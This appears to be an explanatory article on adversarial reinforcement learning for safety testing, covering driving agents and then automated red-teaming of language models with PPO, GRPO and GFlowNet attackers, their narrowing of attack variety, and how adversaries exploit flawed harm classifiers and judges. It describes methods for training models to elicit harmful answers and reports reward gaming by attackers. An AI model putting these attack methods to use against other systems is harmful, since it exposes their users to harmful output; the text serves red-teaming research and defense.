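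In the alternating experiment, the defender's store of training games included every earlier round, and the defender continued to beat every earlier adversary. The old games may have helped it do so. The adversary trained for many more steps, so its store lost each round's games during the next round. It could still beat the earlier defenders, perhaps because the ring attack was general enough to work against all of them. Training the adversary took 18 times as much computing as training the defender, so reducing the computing needed to train adversaries would probably help defenders most.

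#### Training with many opponents

Training against a wider mix of opponents helps, but hasn't been enough to prevent exploitation. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained agents for the fighting game Street Fighter with several methods that keep a population of opponents. These agents were generally harder to exploit than one trained with PPO against the computer alone, but a new PPO adversary still learned to beat each of them more than half the time. People could also beat them fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

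*Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares training recipes for a card game with hidden cards. The agent trained most often against fixed opponents ranked first against four outside opponents: a random player, a rule-based program and two language models. But it finished near the bottom in a playoff among the trained agents. A driving agent's record against the adversaries it trained with could be an equally poor guide to how it handles unfamiliar ones.

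### Why the old adversary is a weak test

Let F(π, α) be the failure rate of system π against adversary α. The worst case is the maximum over all possible adversaries, so for any particular adversary α₁,

max over α of F(π, α) ≥ F(π, α₁)

A trained adversary therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst case. Before retraining, a bound of 95% is evidence of a serious problem. Retraining then changes π specifically to reduce F(π, α₁), and a result of 0% afterwards is compatible with any worst case from 0 to 100%. If a driver brakes too late and also swerves too sharply, an adversary that learned to exploit the braking will stop winning once the braking is fixed. Because its policy is frozen, it won't learn to exploit the swerving.

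A new adversary is a much better test, but one that finds nothing may just have trained badly. Failures are often rarer after retraining, and PPO has difficulty learning from rare failures. Suppose each training run has a 30% chance of finding a remaining fault. Five runs with different seeds would all miss it 17% of the time, and ten runs 3% of the time. Starting some runs from the old adversary and others from scratch searches more widely, since the old adversary adapts quickly but tends to produce variations on the same attack. Reporting the computing used for each attack, as Tseng and colleagues did, also helps readers judge how much a result of "no failures found" means. The same standard applies to language models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains a model alongside an attacker, then tests it with separate attacks that adapt to it.

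The new adversary also needs a reward that excludes failures no system could prevent. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives an extreme example from a game in which two players must cooperate to collect coins. An ordinary adversary refused to collect any, so every tested agent scored zero. An adversary that had to act in its own interest exposed a real flaw in one agent, which expected others always to pass it clockwise.

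None of these tests measures safety in ordinary use, which retraining can make worse. Suppose an attack like the adversary's happens in 1 of every 1,000 journeys, and retraining cuts the crash rate in those journeys from 95% to 0. If it also raises the crash rate in all other journeys from 0.01% to 0.2%, total crashes rise from about 105 to about 200 per 100,000 journeys. Developers can catch this by running the old and new versions through the same ordinary traffic, but crashes this rare take tens of thousands of journeys per version to measure.

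## How does this work when both sides are language models?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To test such a model, developers can train a second language model, the adversary, to write prompts that make the first one fail, a practice known as red teaming. The tested model answers each prompt, and a classifier scores how harmful the answer is, usually from 0 to 1, which serves as the adversary's reward.

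The Markov decision process from the driving tests carries over with few changes. The state is the prompt written so far, and the action is the next token. A 50-token prompt therefore takes 50 steps, and the reward arrives only after the last one, when the tested model has answered. The tested model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. To reduce this noise when measuring success, *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) averages the score over five answers.

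The adversary starts as an ordinary pretrained model that already writes fluent text. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, give the usual objective, which keeps the adversary close to that starting point:

maximise the average of [ score − λ · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Here y is the prompt, π is the adversary's policy and π_ref is the original model. Without the second term, training could lead the adversary to produce strings of tokens that no user would type.

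A test can also run over several turns. In Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues' *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the adversary reads each answer before writing its next message. Every answer gets its own score, so the training algorithm doesn't have to infer which message in a long conversation affected the result.

### Why text favours PPO over DDPG and TD3

DDPG and TD3 follow the slope of the critic's prediction, which works for braking because 3.1 m/s² lies between 3.0 and 3.2. Tokens have no such order, and tokens numbered 5,000 and 5,001 may be unrelated. An actor could output a point in a space of word vectors and round it to the nearest token, but the critic would have been trained only on points that belong to real tokens, so its slope between them might not be a useful guide.

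PPO needs only the probability of each chosen token, which a language model computes anyway. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) describes PPO as a default choice for fine-tuning language models. The case against using DDPG and TD3 here is based on how they work, not on experiments with adversaries that write text.

DQN can choose among discrete tokens, but it would have to compare tens of thousands of values at every step. With one-step targets, the reward would also have to propagate back through the prompt one token at a time. Long text is also difficult for PPO's critic, which must predict from an unfinished prompt how harmful the answer to the finished one will be. The critic is often another large language model, so producing these uncertain estimates takes a lot of compute.

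### GRPO: a group average in place of the critic

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the critic. The adversary writes several prompts for the same goal, and each prompt's advantage is its score compared with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose four prompts score 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the advantages are +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. Every token in a prompt gets that prompt's advantage, and the update uses PPO's clipped ratio. The second prompt becomes slightly more likely because its score of 0.5 is above the group's mean.

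Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Red-Bandit* that PPO has to train a value model, which adds a lot of compute to training, and that GRPO avoids this. But GRPO doesn't credit a good opening separately from a bad ending within one prompt. It also needs several answers from the tested model for every goal, which takes a lot of compute if that model is large.

If all four prompts score 0, or all four score 1, every deviation from the mean is 0. The formula then gives 0 divided by 0, and implementations set the advantages to zero. The group contributes nothing to the policy gradient because there is no evidence that any of its prompts was better than another.

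When the target model rarely fails, most groups contain no successful prompts, so every advantage in them is zero. If each prompt has a 1% chance of success, all 16 prompts in a group fail 85% of the time. A group with exactly one success has a strong effect because the successful prompt gets an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 when half the group succeeds.

Graded scores let the adversary learn before its first full success, but they can also turn noise into a learning signal. Scores of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give the last prompt an advantage of +1.73, which is higher than the clear winner's advantage in the first example. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) adds 0.1 to the standard deviation before dividing, which would cut that advantage to 0.07.

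### From A2C to GRPO

Perez and colleagues introduced this kind of training in 2022, using A2C and a classifier for offensive answers. In 2024, Hong and colleagues used PPO and gave the adversary an extra reward for prompts unlike its earlier ones, because an adversary that maximises the classifier's score alone tends to write near-copies of one prompt.

Recent studies often use GRPO. Bullwinkel and colleagues used it to raise a 14-billion-parameter adversary's success rate against GPT-4.1 from 23% to 79% with a single prompt, and from 59% to 90% over several turns. These gains are over the untrained adversary. The comparison didn't include PPO, so it doesn't show that GRPO finds more failures than PPO would.

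The change of algorithm hasn't solved the problem Hong and colleagues were working on, which is that adversaries settle on a narrow set of approaches. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their adversary did this too, which may explain why a model they trained against it still had trouble with unfamiliar attacks.

### Measuring the loss of variety

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce and measure this narrowing. The adversary was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the tested model was Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4-mini. There were three training runs, each with 24 adversary updates. For each GRPO update, the adversary wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests and received a reward of 1 for each success and 0 otherwise. After every two updates, the tested model trained on the successful attacks.

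Tava measured variety on 26 requests kept out of training. The adversary wrote eight prompts for each request, and a separate network turned every prompt into a vector that roughly represents its meaning. The distance between two prompts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 when the vectors point the same way. The spread for one request is the average distance over all 28 pairs of prompts. The final measure is the sum of the spreads divided by the same sum for the untrained adversary.

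| Training | Spread, relative to the start | The same, for prompts of similar length | Success with the first prompt, before | Success with the first prompt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0% | 77% |

The success rates were measured against the original Phi-4-mini, so changes in the tested model don't affect them. The third column is there because the prompts grew longer during training, and longer prompts had more similar vectors even before training. Length therefore explains part of the fall, but not most of it.

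At the last checkpoint, only 13% to 21% of prompt pairs were near-duplicates by Tava's cutoff, so the adversaries had not collapsed to a single prompt. Variety also didn't fall steadily. In one training run, the spread rose to 1.66 times its starting value after two updates. A tester who checked only then would have concluded that training increases variety.

Tava stopped after seeing that the spread was low in all three training runs, which could exaggerate the result. But the spread typically changed by about 0.05 between checkpoints, so the timing probably explains little of a fall of almost 0.4. A bigger limitation is that all three runs used the same 26 requests and the same network to measure distance.

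#### Where the narrowing comes from

The tested model was learning too, so it might have learned to block all but a few attacks. A second study, Tava's *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), tried the same training with a frozen model. After 12 updates, the spread was 0.50 with the frozen model and 0.89 with the learning one. After 24 updates, the two were almost equal, at 0.52 and 0.55. The range of attacks can therefore narrow even when the tested model is frozen, as it is in most safety tests.

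The difference in timing is less certain. Each version had only one run, and their spreads already differed by 0.16 after two updates, before the tested model had changed in either. A third run with half the learning rate ended at 0.71, but its adversary was also less successful. At similar success rates, it had no more variety than the run at the full learning rate.

The records suggest that the reward probably made the adversary's prompts more alike. From the first update onwards, successful prompts were more similar to one another than prompts in the full set were. Late in the run against a learning model, more than 80% of prompts began with the same four words. Those prompts succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest, so the adversary had nearly stopped using approaches that still worked about half the time. GRPO can cause this because, when about half of a group succeeds,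 a ten-point gap in success produces a difference of about 0.2 in average advantage, which can push the policy in the same direction at every update.

That explanation is still an inference, because Tava neither changed the reward to see whether variety returned nor measured how each update changed the probability of a fixed prompt.

#### Random words don't restore variety

The entropy bonus that PPO and SAC use is a weak remedy here because it rewards randomness over tokens, not over strategies. An adversary with one strategy and 100 equally likely phrasings has an entropy of log 100, or about 4.6, while one with ten equally likely strategies and a single phrasing for each has an entropy of only 2.3.

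Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by training three adversaries for 200 steps each. One had no entropy control, one had an entropy bonus on its first five tokens, and one used a method that rescales updates to keep entropy steady.

| Entropy control | Final entropy per token | Average distance between prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 0.30 | 83.9% |
| Bonus | 1.60 | 0.34 | 73.4% |
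| Rescaled updates | 1.17 | 0.30 | 83.8% |

The bonus raised entropy by more than half but distance by only about an eighth, and it lowered success by ten points. When the researchers read the prompts, they found more varied wording but much the same strategy. A slightly larger bonus made the text incoherent. Each setting had only one adversary, so the small difference in distance could be chance, but the prompts themselves support the main finding.

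### Paying for novelty

A novelty reward is computed on the whole prompt instead of single tokens. *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of training, describes a common version in which the new prompt's vector is compared with those of earlier prompts drawn from a buffer, and the reward is higher when they are less similar. The buffer is used only for this comparison, so PPO doesn't learn from the old prompts.

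The weight on novelty is hard to set. Suppose a repeated successful prompt scores 1 for success and 0.1 for novelty, while a new but harmless prompt scores 0 and 0.9. If the novelty weight is above 1.25, the harmless prompt receives the higher total reward. Rewarding novelty only when a prompt succeeds would prevent this, but then the novelty reward wouldn't help the adversary find its first success.

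Published results for PPO with novelty rewards are poor. Lee and colleagues found that it produced no successful prompts against Gemma-2b-it or Llama-2-7b-chat, two models trained to refuse harmful requests. Kwon and colleagues counted distinct attacks by grouping successful prompts with similar vectors. Plain PPO succeeded with 92% of its 1,024 prompts, but the successful prompts formed only 3 groups. Adding the novelty reward cut success to 37% and raised the number of groups to 4. Both teams were promoting a rival method, though, so they had little reason to tune this one as carefully as its inventors would have.

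Another option is to build in variety by training a separate adversary for each style of prompt. Ziakas and colleagues do this for ten styles, and a simple selection rule learns which style works best on a given model. Because the adversaries are separate, success with one style can't crowd out another during training. The test can still miss failures outside the ten styles, and each adversary's prompts can become less varied within its own style.

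### Sampling in proportion to reward

PPO and GRPO look for the highest average reward, and a policy can reach it by repeating its best prompt. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, have a different goal. They try to produce each prompt y with a probability proportional to its reward:

π(y) = R(y) / Z

where Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. If only three prompts have rewards, of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the adversary should write them 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. For text, this is equivalent to the entropy-based objective behind SAC, applied to the logarithm of the reward.

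Lee and colleagues train towards this goal by reducing

( log Z + log π(y) − log R(y) )²

with Z as an extra number to learn. The loss can use any prompt, whoever wrote it, so the method is off-policy and can replay old successes. In their training, about half the prompts are new and half come from a replay buffer. Oversampling successful prompts doesn't shift the target, because the ideal probability of each prompt is the same however often training uses it. But the buffer also stores the score, so a prompt that scored well by luck keeps its high score each time it is replayed.

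A temperature β controls how much more often the adversary should produce high-scoring prompts, by raising each score to the power 1/β. At β = 1, a prompt that scores 0.9 should appear 1.5 times as often as one that scores 0.6. At β = 0.1, it should appear 58 times as often, which is close to ordinary maximisation. Lee and colleagues found β hard to tune, so they added a second stage. They collected every prompt from the first stage that scored above a threshold and was fluent enough, then trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate them all equally.

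| Method | Success against Gemma-2b-it | Success of the same prompts against Llama-2-7b-chat |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98% | 0% |
| PPO with novelty reward | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 12% | 5% |
| GFlowNet, then imitation | 85% | 27% |

The REINFORCE adversary had the highest success rate in training but wrote almost the same prompt every time, and that prompt failed on the second model. The imitation stage made the largest difference to the GFlowNet. In a comparable run against Llama-2-7b-chat, the first stage took 42 hours and the imitation stage took about two hours, while PPO with novelty rewards took 103 hours. When the tested model changes, a tester can rescore the stored prompts and repeat only the imitation stage.

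Kwon and colleagues remove Z, which is hard to estimate, by comparing prompts in pairs:

( log[ π(y₁) / π(y₂) ] − log[ R(y₁) / R(y₂) ] )²

The method compares prompts in pairs, so the normalizing constant Z, which is the same for both prompts, cancels. It also ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, since noise could easily explain such small differences. The adversary trained this way succeeded with 93% of 1,024 prompts, which formed 134 groups. An ordinary GFlowNet succeeded with 94%, but its prompts formed 18 groups.

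In the same comparison, a GRPO adversary called Jailbreak-R1 had 75 groups but only a 7% success rate. Kwon and colleagues did not retrain it against the tested model, so its low success rate is weak evidence about GRPO. The 75 groups came from about 75 successes, so almost every success counted as a new kind of attack. The number of groups can't exceed the number of successes, so this measure can make an adversary with varied attacks look narrow when few of them succeed.

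The new method's lead shrank on models that none of the compared adversaries had trained against. It found between 35 and 90 groups on four such models, while the best alternative found between 16 and 78. Some of its original gain came from the reward rather than the new loss. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the usual fluency penalty with a better filter, the number of groups found with the older GFlowNet loss rose from 14 to 67. Switching to the new pairwise loss raised it to 108.

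### When the classifier is wrong

The fluency filter was necessary because the classifier gave meaningless text a harm score of about 0.2 to 0.3. An ordinary prompt that the tested model refuses might score close to 0, so gibberish could earn a higher reward. Without a penalty or filter, both kinds of GFlowNet learned to write gibberish and found no successful attacks. The filter checks the few least likely tokens in a prompt and sets the reward to zero if they are too improbable.

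False alarms can outnumber real failures even before training. Suppose the tested model fails on 1% of prompts, and the classifier catches 90% of those failures but also flags 2% of harmless answers. Out of 10,000 prompts, it flags 90 real failures and 198 harmless answers. Training can increase the proportion of false alarms. If a real attack works 5% of the time and an odd phrasing triggers a false alarm 50% of the time, the phrasing gets ten times as much reward on average. GRPO also gives the largest advantage to a success that is the only one in its group, whether or not it is real.

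Some false failures come from the test rather than the classifier's judgement. Liu and colleagues, who test safety filters for a bank, describe a task in which the adversary must get a given piece of personal data past a detector. If the adversary leaves the data out, the detector correctly finds nothing, but a poorly designed reward counts that as a success for the adversary. They therefore check that the data is present before giving any credit. They also discard episodes in which the tested system returned nothing or the judge's output was unreadable.

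They then examined Claude Opus 4.8, the language model that judged their other tests. They picked out 274 attempts that it had counted as successes but whose written explanations suggested it had rewarded the wrong thing. One researcher reviewed them by hand and found that the adversary had not achieved its assigned goal in any of them. Because they chose suspicious cases, this doesn't show how often the judge is wrong. A second model rejected 223 of the 274, but they haven't tested whether using it as the reward would produce a better adversary.

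Training a model to imitate the judge isn't enough to fix such errors, because a model that agrees with the judge also repeats its mistakes. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on the judge's verdicts and raised its agreement with the judge from 53% to 92%.

Using one classifier for training and another for the final measurement offers some protection, because a trick that fools the first may not fool the second. Bullwinkel et al. and Ziakas et al. do this, and *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) adds a check by human readers. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) instead has the tested model judge its own answers in some of the training. This removes the need for a strong outside judge, but a model that fails to detect harm in a request may also fail to detect it in its own answer.

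Tava used the same classifier for the reward and for the success rates, with no human check. Some of the rise in success could therefore come from the adversary learning what the classifier accepts, and the narrowing could partly reflect which outputs the classifier scores highly.

A tester can estimate what share of the credited failures are false by reading a random sample of them. If 20 of 100 are false, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 13% to 29%. The sample has to come from the trained adversary, because a classifier that was accurate on ordinary prompts may be much less accurate on prompts written to make it credit a failure.
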